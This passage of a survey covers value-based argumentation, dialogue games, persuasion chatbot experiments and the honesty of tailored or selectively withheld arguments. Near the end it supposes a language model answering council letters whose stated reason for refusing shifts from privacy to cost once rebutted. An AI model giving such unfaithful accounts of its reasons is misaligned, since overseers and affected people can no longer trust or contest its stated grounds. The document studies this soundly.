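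A bad correction would spread as widely as a good one. In the medical test, the researchers could check the results against answers that an oncologist had approved, but a moral dispute has no such answers to check against.

### Confidence and importance in one number

The systems above give a user one recommendation or score to challenge. Evaluative AI instead presents several hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, and leaves the choice to the user. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such systems on quantitative argument graphs. Its example links symptoms to diagnoses and diagnoses to treatments. With every starting strength at 0.5, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, scores 0.31. A doctor can challenge any symptom, link or number in the graph, or the ranking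 itself.

The paper also warns that users may add misleading evidence, deliberately or by accident. As partial safeguards, it suggests restricting who can contribute and giving more weight to trusted sources. Both would leave some people less able to contest a decision, possibly including the opponents with the most reason to object.

It also allows a starting strength to represent either an argument's importance or confidence that the argument is valid. This ambiguity is serious for the resident of Mill Road, because both readings give the same graph and the same final score of 0.1 but require different objections. If 0.8 is the council's confidence that the camera would photograph every passing car, the manufacturer's specification could settle the dispute. But if everyone already knows that it would, and 0.8 is how much the council cares about drivers' privacy, the specification would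 not help her. She would do better to argue that drivers have little claim to privacy on a public road, or that saving lives matters more.

She also can't tell what the number commits the council to. Suppose the same privacy argument has a strength of 0.8 on Mill Road and 0.3 on the road outside the town hall. If the numbers represent confidence, the difference may be reasonable, because the two cameras may work differently. If they represent importance, the council is applying a double standard. In a value-based framework, she could hold the council to its ranking of privacy and life on both roads.

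The update rule also involves moral choices. Suppose privacy isn't an issue, and the proposal's only supporting argument is that the camera would save lives, with a strength of 0.8. Five residents each raise a minor inconvenience with a strength of 0.3. Together these come to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, so the proposal falls to 0.48 and the council rejects it. Someone might accept all six strengths and still believe that no number of minor inconveniences should outweigh a life. That is an objection to how DF-QuAD combines arguments, which they can't express in the graph. A value order has the opposite fault, because lower-ranked considerations can never add up to defeat a higher one.

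### Putting values into the graph

A defender of quantitative graphs might reply that a designer can include values in them. The council could publish a starting strength for each value, perhaps 0.9 for life and 0.8 for privacy, and give it to every argument that rests on that value. Doubts about the facts would then be separate attacking arguments. The resident would know that 0.8 measured the importance of privacy, and she could object if a privacy argument about another road started below 0.8.

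Arrow weights offer another solution. In their 2025 paper, Yin and colleagues use an argument's starting strength to represent prior belief in it, and arrow weights to represent its relevance or a user's preferences. A council that is certain about the intrusion but gives it a weight of 0.8 would have a starting strength of 1 and an arrow weight of 0.8, multiplied as 1 × 0.8. A council that is 80 percent confident and treats any intrusion as decisive would have 0.8 × 1. DF-QuAD gives the same result for both, but the resident can now see which number to dispute.

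The council could also enter "life matters more than privacy" as an argument that attacks the privacy argument. The resident could then support it and the council's lawyers could attack it. But the standard quantitative graph, unlike Modgil and Bench-Capon's, doesn't let arguments attack arrows, so the preference would have to attack the privacy argument itself, which would weaken that argument everywhere it appears.

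Suppose the same privacy argument also counts against a plan to sell the camera's pictures to advertisers. With the numbers used earlier, a preference argument of strength 0.75 would cut the privacy argument's strength from 0.8 to 0.2 and raise the camera proposal's score from 0.1 to 0.4. If the advertising plan also starts at 0.5, its score would rise by the same amount, although it saves no lives. The council could avoid this by using a separate graph for each proposal, as ArgEval does for each treatment. But then the council could again give privacy a different strength in each graph.

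Arrow weights can avoid both problems if the designer labels every argument with its value, as in a value-based framework, and requires all arrows from privacy arguments to share one weight. The council could not lower that weight without also lowering it for the advertising plan, so the weight would work as an ethical commitment. Yin and colleagues' algorithm adjusts each arrow separately, so it would need this restriction added.

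## Whether revealing its values helps or harms an agent in a dispute

If a council publicly fixes one weight for privacy, residents can hold it to that weight. But anyone who wants something from the council also learns which arguments are likely to work, and can use them without finding them convincing. Stating one's values is therefore partly a tactical decision. Researchers have studied it mainly through dialogue games, in which two players take turns putting forward arguments under fixed rules.

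### A game in which the challenger picks the ranking

Bench-Capon models persuasion as a game between a defender, who puts forward an argument, and a challenger, who tries to show that it is indefensible. He starts from an earlier game without values, which has three moves:

- COUNTER: either player attacks the argument that the other has just played.
- BACKUP: a challenger who has no attack on the latest argument goes back and attacks one of the defender's earlier arguments in a different way.
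- RETRACT: the defender returns to the original claim and tries a new defence, but may not rebuild the old one.

A defender needs RETRACT when two answers conflict. Suppose the challenger has two attacks on the claim. The defender answers the first with V, then finds that the only answer to the second is W, and that V attacks W. The defender then has to withdraw V and look for another answer to the first attack.

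Winning this game need not persuade the challenger, because the defender has shown only that the claim belongs to some preferred extension, and the challenger may prefer a different one. When values are used, however, each full ranking of them normally leaves only one preferred extension. If the challenger can choose any ranking and still can't defeat the claim, they have no alternative position and must accept it.

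Bench-Capon therefore adds a fourth move, VALUE, which only the challenger may play, because the defender has to persuade the challenger. When one argument attacks another that rests on a different value, the challenger may declare that the attacked argument's value ranks higher, unless they have already committed to the opposite ranking. If they do, the attack fails and play returns to the attacked argument.

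The declaration binds both players for the rest of the game. Neither may use any attack from the lower value on the higher one, including attacks nobody has made yet. The challenger is also committed to whatever follows from the declaration. For example, a challenger who has already ranked liberty above life and now ranks life above property must also rank liberty above property.

In the insulin case, the defender claims that Hal may take Carla's insulin to save his life (A). The challenger replies that this endangers Carla's life (F), and the defender answers that Hal can compensate her (C).

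| Move | Game without values | Game with values |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Defender | Claims A | Claims A |
| 2. Challenger | COUNTER with F | COUNTER with F |
| 3. Defender | COUNTER with C | COUNTER with C |
| 4. Challenger | COUNTER with D | VALUE: life above property |
| Result | Only E attacks D, but A attacks E, so the defender can't use it | C no longer defeats F, and nothing else in the graph attacks F |

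In the game with values, the challenger can't play D, the argument that nobody should die because they are poor. The dispute has moved from life to property, and Bench-Capon's shortcut rules out arguments that return to an earlier value. The challenger would lose without the VALUE move, which lets them avoid accepting A, although the defender may still accept it under a different ranking.

The same declaration would backfire if the challenger had opened with B, the argument that Hal infringes Carla's property rights, because ranking life above property would cancel B's attack on A. The challenger would first have to play BACKUP and attack A with F instead.

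The challenger in this game benefits from not declaring a ranking at the start, because they can wait to see which ranking defeats the claim and then declare that one. The defender can therefore persuade them only of claims that hold under every ranking. A challenger who had announced at the start that property comes first would have lost, because C defeats both B and F under that ranking. If the challenger had instead announced that life comes first, they would not have lost, but the defender would have known that C could not defeat F and could have looked for evidence that Carla had insulin to spare.

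Under the rules, challengers can declare a ranking they don't hold. Someone who really puts property first can say "life first" to escape an unwelcome conclusion. Declaring the ranking in advance prevents this, which helps the defender and hurts the challenger.

### Saving one argument by accepting another

The challenger's advantage shrinks once they also have a position to defend. Suppose the defender says that Hal has an absolute right to take the insulin, and the challenger says that he may take it only if he pays. The challenger then has to defend C, the argument for compensation, which rests on property, against D, which rests on life. To do so, they must rank property above life.

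That commitment removes the challenger's means of rejecting A. F was the attack that worked, but only because life ranked above property. With property ranked first, C defeats F, and the challenger has to accept that Hal was justified. The defender is no better off, because in this graph A and C are either both accepted or both rejected. Each side has to accept the other's argument or give up its own. Bench-Capon calls this mutual persuasion and leaves a full definition of the extended game to later work.

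He also notes that people commonly establish an audience's preferences on an uncontroversial issue, then show that those preferences lead to a conclusion the audience finds less comfortable. A civil liberties group might ask a government whether the police should search every car for drunk drivers. The government says no, because freedom matters more than the lives such searches would save. The group then turns to speed cameras, which the government defends as a way of saving lives.

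This could expose a real inconsistency. It could also be a trap, because a search is far more intrusive than a photograph, and a simple ranking of freedom above life leaves out that difference. A government that can state a principle about degrees of intrusion is safer than one that has declared only a ranking. The group also learns more from the principle, because it can then argue about how intrusive the cameras are.

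### Rankings that emerge from the dispute

Bench-Capon and colleagues think people usually come to a debate with only conclusions they want to reach or avoid, not a ranking of their values, so an agent may have no ranking to disclose.

Their method has a party sort the arguments into desired, rejected and optional ones. A politician writing a manifesto might reject every argument for raising taxes, because raising them would lose votes, and insist on the arguments for a few core policies. Other arguments are optional, and the politician adopts them only where they help. A lawyer's desired arguments are those needed to win the case, together with well-established precedents that nobody can ignore.

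The ranking then comes out of a dialogue between a proponent, who builds the position, and an opponent, who looks for faults in it. The opponent first points out any desired arguments that defeat each other, and the proponent has to declare preferences under which those attacks fail. After that, the opponent brings attacks from outside the position. The proponent tries four responses, in this order:

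1. Add an optional argument that is sure to defeat the attacker under the preferences declared so far, and that doesn't conflict with the position.
2. Declare a preference under which the attack fails.
3. Add an optional argument and declare the preference it needs to be sure of defeating the attacker.
4. Add an optional argument that does conflict with the position, and declare enough preferences to remove the conflict.

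The order reflects how much each response commits the proponent to. Bench-Capon and colleagues count a new preference as a greater commitment than a new argument, because an argument may need defending later, while a preference limits every later response. They prove that the dialogue finds a workable position whenever one exists.

The twelve-argument version of the insulin case distinguishes Hal's life and wealth from Carla's. Suppose both have money and look for a position they can share, in which Hal takes the insulin and compensates Carla. The opponent objects that taking the insulin costs Carla money, and the proponent replies that Hal's life matters more than Carla's wealth. The opponent then objects that compensation costs Hal money, and the proponent replies that Carla's life matters more than Hal's wealth.

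Those two preferences are enough. Four values allow six comparisons, and four of them remain open, including Hal's life against Carla's life. Six of the 24 strict rankings fit what the proponent has said.

Suppose Hal now wants to keep his money. He drops the argument for compensation and adds one that Carla should buy her own insulin. The opponent objects that this would cost her money, and the proponent has to declare that Hal's wealth matters more than Carla's. Nobody needed that preference while Hal was willing to pay. If someone had asked him beforehand how he ranked his money against hers, he might truthfully have said he didn't know. Carla can't share the new position, because she wants compensation.

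This method can look like rationalization, because the party picks its conclusions first and then finds values to fit them. The politician's reason for rejecting tax rises is openly electoral. Bench-Capon and colleagues answer that values impose consistency, since a preference declared to save one argument applies to every other argument with those values. But each dialogue starts with no preferences, so a politician could be consistent within every debate and still reverse the ranking between debates. The consistency requirement would have much force only if commitments carried over from one debate to the next.

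An agent without a full ranking of its values can still disclose something. In this framework, an audience is any set of preferences that doesn't run in a circle, so a partial ranking qualifies. Hal could say that one person's life matters more than another person's money, and that he has never had to compare his money with Carla's. He could describe the cases in which he formed his preferences, so that an opponent could argue that the present case is different. He could also say which conclusions he is trying to protect. Although a negotiator would be most reluctant to make this last disclosure, it may be the most useful, because the opponent would then know where Hal is likely to form a new preference rather than concede.

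### Arguing from the other side's values

Two agents can sometimes agree on what to do without either disclosing its ranking of values. Black and Atkinson's *Agreeing what to do* describes agents that share a goal but each have their own arguments and their own ranking. Each argument is that an action would achieve the goal and promote or demote some value. On its turn, an agent agrees to a proposal it finds acceptable, given its own arguments and those it has heard. If no proposal is acceptable, it argues for an action it accepts, objects to one it doesn't, or offers to end the dialogue.

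In one example, two agents want to go out to dinner. The first cares most about distance and the second about cost. The second suggests a Chinese restaurant because it is cheap. The first prefers an Italian restaurant because it is nearby, but argues for it by saying that it is also cheap. The second agrees, so they choose the same restaurant for different reasons. Neither needed to know how the other ranked its values, although the second agent's remark about price was a good clue to its ranking.

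The first agent could instead have said that the Italian restaurant was nearby, which would have made the dialogue longer. In other cases the wrong choice of argument loses the agreement altogether. Black and Atkinson give an abstract example, adapted here to two councillors who are discussing a speed camera:

| | First councillor | Second councillor |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Life, privacy, compliance, budget | Budget, privacy, compliance, life |
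| Arguments known at the start | The camera would raise money; it would intrude on privacy | The camera would save lives; it would make drivers obey the limit |

The second councillor starts out in favour of the camera because she has heard no objection. Suppose she argues that drivers would obey the limit. The first councillor ranks privacy above compliance, so he replies that the camera would intrude on privacy. She ranks privacy above both compliance and life, so she turns against the camera as well, and the discussion ends without a decision. If she had said that the camera would save lives, he would have agreed at once.

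Both councillors would also have favoured the camera if they had known all four arguments. Because the first councillor did not reveal his ranking, he missed a result he would have wanted. When the parties share a goal, an agent can benefit from revealing its values, because the other side then knows which of several true arguments to offer.

In *Choosing persuasive arguments for action*, Black and Atkinson later gave their agents a way to estimate this information. The agent making a proposal gives each value a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly it believes that this is the recipient's "winning value", meaning the value behind an argument for some action that the recipient would accept. This may not be the value the recipient ranks highest, since there may be no good argument based on that one. The agent then picks an argument whose value has the highest score.

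The scores might come from past dealings or from the agent's own preferences, or all start at 0.5. They change when the recipient turns a proposal down. A refusal doesn't prove that the agent picked the wrong value. The recipient may know a decisive objection to that one action, or may favour another action only because it hasn't heard the proposer's objection to it. The size of the reduction depends on how many such explanations remain:

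- The score normally falls by 0.1.
- It falls by 0.2 if the proposer has no objections left to raise against any action.
- It falls by 0.4 if the proposer has no further arguments from that value.
- It falls to 0 if the proposer has neither.

Black and Atkinson give an example in which the proposer starts with a wrong model of the other agent's values. Two friends want to spend Saturday together. The proposer thinks company is the other's winning value and gives it a score of 1, with 0.9 for distance and 0.8 each for variety and money. In fact, the other friend ranks money first and company last. The proposer suggests a restaurant for the company, and the other friend objects that it is far away. The proposer then suggests a picnic because it would be nearby, and the other friend objects that it would be nothing new. The proposer finally says a picnic would be cheap, and the other friend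 agrees.

The proposer's wrong model of the friend led to two failed proposals. (Black and Atkinson lower the score for distance to 0.7 after the second one. By their own rule it should fall to 0, but the next choice would be the same.) If the friend had said "money matters most to me", the proposer could have started with the cheap picnic. The example of the councillors shows that a wrong guess can also do lasting damage, by prompting an objection that changes the proposer's own mind.

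Suppose some action would be acceptable to both agents if they pooled all their arguments. If the proposer finds that action acceptable at any point and knows the recipient's winning value for the pooled arguments, the dialogue is guaranteed to end in agreement.

However, it may not be agreement on that action. In another of Black and Atkinson's examples, with the details supplied here, one friend cares most about distance and the other about money. Each ranks variety second, company third, and the other's top value last. The first friend knows that the picnic site charges a lot and that a museum would be good for company. The second knows that the picnic would make a change and that the site is far away. The second suggests the picnic for variety, and the first agrees.

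Each agent knew an objection that the other would have found decisive. If they had shared all their arguments, both would have rejected the picnic and chosen the museum. Neither raised its objection because, under the strategy, an agent objects only to actions that it rejects itself. Knowing each other's rankings could have prevented this, but only if they had used that knowledge to work out which objections the other needed to hear. An agent determined to have the picnic could have used it to decide which objections to withhold.

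### A simulation of argument against no argument

Black and Bentley (2011), in *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, tested how often such dialogues succeed. They compared the system with a simple method of forming a consensus, in which two agents exchange no arguments but list the actions they already accept and look for one on both lists.

Each run began with a random dispute involving 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 values and 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 actions. The number of arguments ranged from 2 to a maximum of twice the number of values times the number of actions. Arguments for and against an action were equally likely. Each agent got half of the arguments and a random ordering of the values. Black and Bentley ran every combination of these three numbers 1,000 times, about 1.8 million runs in all.

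Each result's score depended on who would accept the chosen action if both agents knew all the arguments. The action scored 3 if both would accept it, 2 if only one would, and 1 if neither would. Failure to agree scored 0.

The simple method failed more than half the time, while up to 90 percent of dialogues succeeded under some settings. In every run where the simple method found an agreement, the dialogue did too. The simple method produced the better result in fewer than 3 percent of runs. With only two actions to choose from, though, the two methods tied more often than the dialogue won, so the dialogue's extra computation may not be worthwhile.

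The agents could also reach bad agreements. When they had more than about 80 percent of all possible arguments between them (95 percent when there were only two values), an agreement reached by either method was likely to be one that neither agent would have accepted with full information. The picnic is a small example of this.

These results support exchanging arguments, but they are weak evidence for disclosing a ranking of values. No agent in the simulation declares its ranking or models the other's. Each argument names its value, so the agents do reveal something about their values, but Black and Bentley didn't separate the effect of this from the effect of learning new facts about the actions. A third group of agents that announced their rankings at the start would have tested disclosure directly.

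The comparison also favours the dialogue somewhat. When the simple method finds several acceptable actions, the comparison scores it on the worst one. The agents are also cooperative. They share a goal, don't mislead each other and agree whenever they can. Black and Bentley themselves question whether randomly generated disputes resemble real ones.

### Tailored arguments and sincerity

The diner who praised the Italian restaurant's prices wanted to go there because it was close. Bench-Capon wouldn't call this insincere, because the diner does believe the conclusion, though for a different reason. That seems right in this case, since the restaurant is cheap, the other diner cares about cost, and both get what they want.

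Bench-Capon's defence is weaker for a speaker who has no other grounds. A salesperson who would recommend either restaurant for a commission can make the same true remark about prices, and the listener can't tell from the argument whether the speaker has other grounds. The defence also doesn't cover omissions. In the picnic example, both friends believe the conclusion and neither says anything false, yet each leaves out the one fact that would have changed the other's mind. They can plead ignorance of each other's rankings, but not once the rankings are public.

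Software already tailors arguments to people's stated concerns. *Towards Ethical Argumentative Persuasive Chatbots*, by Al Anaissy, Vesic and Nevejans, describes an experiment by Hadoux and Hunter in which users picked counterarguments from a menu and a chatbot replied. One version chose its rebuttals at random. The other chose the rebuttal whose type of concern mattered most to the user, and it was more persuasive. A concern here is an issue that an argument raises or addresses, so it works much like the value attached to an argument in a VAF.

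Other results in their survey are less clear. Chalaguine and Hunter built a chatbot that inferred a person's concern about Covid-19 vaccination from what they typed and answered that concern. It persuaded people better than a static page listing the ten most common rebuttals, but it was also interactive, so the tailoring may not explain the difference. By contrast, Altay and colleagues found that people who scrolled through all the counterarguments and rebuttals about genetically modified food changed their attitudes more than people who clicked only on the ones that interested them, apparently because they spent longer reading.

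In a study of persuasion styles rather than values, Kaptein and colleagues found that people were easier to influence when they chose whether the system would appeal to authority or to consensus than when it predicted their preference from their behaviour or personality. The researchers' explanation is that people felt committed to their choice. If disclosing values has the same effect, an agent that announces what it cares about may become easier to persuade, both because its opponent learns its values and because it wants to act consistently with what it said.

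The chatbots in these experiments chose their replies from a fixed set of arguments. A language model can write new arguments for a particular listener, so anyone who publishes a value order should expect some opponents to use such a model.

As a safeguard, Al Anaissy and colleagues propose that the chatbot end each conversation by showing the user a graph of the arguments it used. The graph would include the arguments' sources, who put each one forward, how they attack or support each other, and which persuasive techniques the chatbot used. Users could also rate how ethical they found the arguments. The researchers add that this openness would increase trust, which could make the chatbot more persuasive. That effect could undermine the safeguard, especially since users would see the graph only after the persuasion had happened.

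The problem in the picnic example lay in the arguments that nobody used, so a graph of the arguments used would also miss it. An agent that has disclosed its ranking can ask for the missing arguments directly. For example, a council that has said it ranks life first can ask a camera manufacturer, "Do you know of any evidence that your cameras cause crashes?" The manufacturer might still lie, but it could no longer claim that it hadn't realised the council would want to know.

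## Whether people accept arguments according to the values behind them

The council's question to the manufacturer is useful only if the council's announced ranking determines which arguments would persuade it. A VAF predicts that an attack will fail for anyone who ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's, and will otherwise succeed. If people don't judge arguments this way, an opponent could know someone's whole value order and still not know which rebuttals will work.

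Experiments in this area can measure whether people accept an argument, understand it, or rebut it. Suppose a motorist reads a council's case for a speed camera. She understands it if she can restate the council's reasons in a form the council would recognise. She rebuts it if she raises an objection that would defeat the case if correct, so the council has to answer it. One outcome doesn't guarantee another. An argument about safety could persuade her even if she never realises that the council mainly wants the fines, and she could understand the council perfectly and still have no good reply. The claim that stated values help an opponent concerns understanding and rebuttal, but most of the experiments measure acceptance.

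### Students judge the insulin case

Bodanza and Freidin (2023), in *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, report what they believe are the first psychological tests of VAFs. Their four experiments had 64, 62, 56 and 74 participants, all students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, with no background in logic or argumentation theory.

The first two experiments used the insulin case, with Martina in place of Hal. Students read versions of Bench-Capon's first four arguments, which appeal to Martina's life (A), Carla's property (B), replacing the insulin (C) and being too poor to replace it (D). They said which values each argument promotes, how important those values are, which arguments conflict, which defeat which, and which win the debate. To judge importance, they compared life and property directly in the first experiment and rated each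 from 1 to 10 in the second.

Bodanza and Freidin then used each student's own answers to predict which arguments that student would accept. They compared a VAF with Dung's theory, which does not include values, and with a simple rule under which people accept any argument that promotes the value they prefer, regardless of attacks. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with 95 percent confidence intervals. The third experiment used a criminal trial.

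| Method | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAF | 69.6 (65.3–73.9) | 69.4 (66.2–72.7) | 49.1 (44.2–54.0) |
| Dung's theory | 66.4 (63.2–69.6) | 68.5 (66.0–71.1) | 44.6 (39.6–49.7) |
| Preferred value only | 71.9 (69.1–74.6) | 62.9 (60.2–65.6) | 59.8 (54.9–64.7) |

No method was clearly best in the insulin case. The three methods did about equally well in the first experiment, and the VAF did better than the simple rule in the second. Bodanza and Freidin suspect that separate ratings measured the students' preferences less well than a direct comparison did. In both experiments, they tested the VAF only on students who had linked each argument to at most one value.

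All three methods look weak compared with simply guessing that every student would accept A and C and reject B and D. Going by the published acceptance rates, that guess would have been right about 75 percent of the time in the first experiment and 74 percent in the second. It benefits from hindsight, but it uses no information about anybody's values.

The VAF did worst on argument D. Nothing attacks D in the four-argument graph, so it should be acceptable under every ranking, but only 1 percent of students accepted it in the first experiment and 4 percent in the second. The students probably had objections of their own. When Bodanza and Freidin invited them to add missing arguments, 19 of the 62 wrote something, and 11 of those either objected to D or said that Martina must replace the insulin. One pointed out that Carla might run out too, which is close to argument F in Bench-Capon's fuller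 graph. The result therefore shows that a person can have a decisive objection that their value order doesn't reveal, but it doesn't show that people ignore values.

The students also labelled the arguments differently from Bench-Capon. He assigns C to property, but only one student in the first experiment agreed, while 38 percent assigned it to life and 31 percent to both. The label affects which rebuttals work. For someone who ranks life first, F defeats A in the full graph only because C counts as a property argument. If that person thinks C protects life, C defeats F. An opponent therefore needs to know how the other person labels the arguments as well as how they rank the values.

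### Dismissing an attack without accepting the attacker

The third experiment tested the VAF prediction more directly. Argument A is that X should be convicted because the evidence shows he was responsible for the crime. Argument B is that the evidence is illegal, so the court can't use it to convict him. Seventy percent of students agreed that B attacks A, and only 18 percent thought that A attacks B. Under a VAF, students who rank evidence above legality should accept both arguments, because B's attack fails and nothing attacks B. All other students should accept only B.

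The most informative group is the 27 students who gave the arguments the expected values and did not rank legality first. Among those who ranked evidence first, eight accepted only A and one accepted both, so B's attack failed, but nearly all of them also rejected B. Among those who ranked the values equally, nine accepted only A and five accepted only B, although B's attack should have succeeded for all of them.

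The VAF correctly predicted the responses of 6 of the 27 students. Bodanza and Freidin hypothesized that people who dismiss an attack also reject the attacking argument, and they report that their hypothesis was right about 23. But that figure counts every student who accepted at most one argument as a correct prediction. For students who ranked the values equally, the hypothesis predicts, as a VAF does, that they accept only B. The hypothesis was right about 13 students if we count only those who accepted exactly what it predicts.

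This affects what an opponent can take as conceded. In a VAF, an argument whose attack fails still counts as conceded unless something else defeats it, but most of the students who put evidence first did not concede the attacking argument. This may be because they were asked which argument they would accept "as the winner". Someone who thinks "the evidence is illegal, but convict him anyway" could reasonably name only A. Bodanza and Freidin also cite an earlier study by Rosenfeld and Kraus in which a significant share of people did accept conflicting arguments.

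In the fourth experiment, students judged three arguments about a trial, then judged the same arguments with the verdicts reversed. No student chose exactly the set that a VAF predicts, but every predicted set contained two arguments and most students named only one. About 35 percent named at least one argument from the predicted set, which is a fairer measure. The simple rule about preferred values was right for 77 percent of students who saw one version first and 64 percent of those who saw the other first.

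About a fifth of the students changed the relative importance they gave to evidence and legality when the verdicts changed. There was a slight tendency to favour whichever value helped the accused, but the sample is too small to establish it. Bench-Capon, in *Audiences and Argument Strength*, accepts that people frequently reorder their values. He adds that they also differ in which authorities they trust and how much risk they will take, so describing an audience by its values alone oversimplifies it. An opponent who relies on a ranking from an earlier dispute may therefore choose the wrong rebuttal.

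Bodanza and Freidin stress that their results don't refute VAFs as a standard for how people ought to reason. They used very few scenarios and plan to test more. All four experiments measured acceptance. The students never had to restate anyone's position, and the few who wrote objections did so without seeing an opponent's values.

### Chatbots that address a person's concerns

Experiments on tailored chatbots usually rank a person's concerns, such as comfort or cost, instead of their values, which are more often moral or social principles. Opposing arguments can address the same concern. For example, "cycling will improve your health" and "cycling will make you breathe exhaust fumes" are both about health, but the first is an argument for cycling and the second is an argument against it.

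A VAF also uses the ranking of values to decide which attacks fail, whereas *Comfort or safety?* (Hadoux and Hunter, 2019) uses the ranking of concerns only to choose what to say next. Bench-Capon thinks values and concerns play "exactly the same role", and that the word "values" suits legal and moral debates better, while "concerns" suits advice about diet. He may be right about the concepts, but the experiments on concerns don't test whether an attack based on a lower-ranked concern fails, as a VAF predicts it would.

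Hadoux and Hunter asked 49 people to compare concerns about city cycling in pairs. The researchers could identify a most important concern, or a few tied for first, for only 22 of them. The other 27 had too many ties or had circular preferences, such as health over time, time over comfort and comfort over health. A VAF audience can't have circular preferences, so these people may have had no value order to disclose. But when the same 49 people chose the most persuasive counterargument to each of six statements, their choices mostly followed their stated preferences. This is some of the better evidence that knowing a person's priorities helps predict which counterarguments they will find convincing.

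One study compared tailored and random replies using two chatbots that tried to persuade British commuters to cycle to work. The tailored chatbot had 50 users and predicted their concerns from their answers to personality and demographic questions. The random chatbot had 49 users. Before and after the chat, users rated their belief that they should cycle to work on a scale from −5 to 5.

With the tailored chatbot, 26 percent of users moved towards cycling and 12 percent moved away from it. With the random one, 22 percent moved towards it and 24 percent moved away. The average change was 0.33 with the tailored chatbot and −0.06 with the random one. Hadoux and Hunter report a statistically significant difference, but in their test they treat the tailored chatbot's results as exact, as if another 50 users would have responded in the same proportions. An ordinary chi-square test, on counts reconstructed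 from the percentages, gives a p-value of about 0.27. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, a difference at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time.

A larger study from the same line of research, *Strategic argumentation dialogues for persuasion*, modelled beliefs as well as concerns. Two students who care equally about their health need different replies if one won't quit smoking for fear of gaining weight and the other for fear of losing weight. In the study, two chatbots discussed whether to abolish the £9,000 fee at British universities, each arguing against the user's initial opinion. The tailored chatbot, which had 126 users, estimated their beliefs and concerns from data on other people, then simulated possible continuations of the dialogue to choose its next argument. The comparison chatbot, which had 119 users, chose its arguments at random.

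Opinions changed significantly among users of the tailored chatbot but not among users of the random one. This doesn't show that the tailored chatbot was better, which would require comparing the two changes directly. The groups' final opinions did not differ significantly. On a scale from −3 to 3, users who had wanted to abolish the fee changed by an average of 0.146 with the tailored chatbot and 0.094 with the random one. Users who had wanted to keep it changed more with the random chatbot, by an average of 0.309 compared with 0.224. No chatbot in the study used concerns alone, so the effect of concerns can't be separated from that of beliefs.

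One result counts against Dung's theory as a description of people. The chatbot answered every argument the user raised in 83 percent of the tailored dialogues and 65 percent of the random ones. Under Dung's theory, those users should then have accepted the chatbot's conclusion, but users' opinions barely changed.

*Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* (Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues, 2019) reports a clearer success. A chatbot that used only counterarguments addressing the user's concern, such as health or the environment, had a greater effect on people's intention to eat less meat than one that ignored concerns. Like the other chatbot experiments, this one measured acceptance.

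### Values in online arguments

People who argue in their own words may behave differently from people who pick objections from a menu. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses data from 2013 to 2015 from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. A language model labelled each comment for 19 values, such as achievement and concern for society, and the researchers measured how far apart the poster and the commenter were on the values both mentioned.

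Their first analysis covered the discussions under 135 posts. The distance in the opening exchange did not significantly predict a delta, but the distance over the whole conversation did. The odds of a delta were about 32 percent lower for each standard deviation of extra distance. In a second sample, of 704 commenters, the researchers compared the poster's values with those the commenter usually expressed in other discussions. There, the odds were only about 8 percent lower per standard deviation.

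Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh suggest that successful commenters gradually emphasise the values the poster cares about. But posters may instead start to echo the commenter's values as they are persuaded. The study also measures which values people endorse or oppose, not how they rank them. It therefore supports the general idea that shared values are associated with acceptance, but it doesn't test whether a ranking determines which attacks fail.

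### Whether seeing an opponent's values improves a rebuttal

None of these experiments tested whether people rebut an opponent better after seeing the opponent's values. A brief search, which did not cover psychology journals, found no study that did. The central empirical claim for disclosure, that it improves rebuttals, rests for now on the formal theory and worked examples.

Two studies come closer to this report's question because their participants wrote rebuttals. While preparing their chatbot, Chalaguine and colleagues asked meat eaters and vegetarians to counter common reasons for eating meat, then asked other people to select the counterarguments that communicated their message best. On average, meat eaters selected 3.95 of every 10 counterarguments written by fellow meat eaters and 3.6 of every 10 written by vegetarians, but the top choice for each reason came from a vegetarian.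 Sharing the audience's habits therefore gave writers little advantage. However, the raters judged how well each counterargument communicated, not whether a meat eater would have to answer it.

*ArguMentor* (2024) describes a system that led people to write more counterarguments on economic, political and social topics, but that doesn't necessarily make the counterarguments better. For example, if a motorist writes six objections based on the value the council ranks last, the council doesn't have to answer any of them.

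Understanding of the other side's reasons has received even less attention. *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) had people chat with a bot and then rate the conversation for qualities such as clarity and persuasiveness. These ratings don't measure understanding, since a person could find a conversation clear and still misstate the other side's reasons.

People may also not use an opponent's values even if they see them. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh cite Feinberg and Willer, who found that people rarely recast an argument in the other side's moral terms, even when offered a cash prize for being persuasive. They may not think of it, or they may not know how. Showing them the opponent's ranking of values might prompt them to try, but it wouldn't teach them how.

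A fairly simple direct test would give two groups of motorists the same case for a speed camera. One group would also read the council's value order, and the other would read an equally long passage about the camera's technology. Each motorist would then restate the council's reasons and write one rebuttal. Council officials who did not know which group a motorist was in would judge whether the restatement was accurate and whether they would have to answer the rebuttal.

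## Whether a language model's stated values are the ones that drive it

That test assumes that the council acts on the value order it published. Suppose the council has a language model answer its letters about speed cameras, with the instruction "We rank life first, then privacy, then compliance, then budget." In a value-based argumentation framework (VAF), such an order determines which attacks fail. In a language model, the order is a line of text in the prompt, and "we put privacy above compliance" is a line of text in the reply. Either may be connected to the decision, but the decision may also depend on the wording of the question, habits from training, or an answer the model has just read.

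If a model's stated values are not the ones that drive it, an opponent would notice after a successful rebuttal. Suppose a resident asks for a camera on Mill Road, and the model refuses, citing drivers' privacy. She points out that the camera photographs only speeding cars. The model accepts her point but still refuses, now citing the cost. The care robot also had a second sufficient reason for one of its decisions, but someone could look it up because it was a numbered clause, whereas nobody can list the causes of the model's refusal by reading its reply.

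Researchers can study the values that a model or its operator says it has, infer values from the arguments it writes, or observe which value it follows when it has to choose between two. Only these choices show whether a value affects what the model does.

### A judge with adjustable weights

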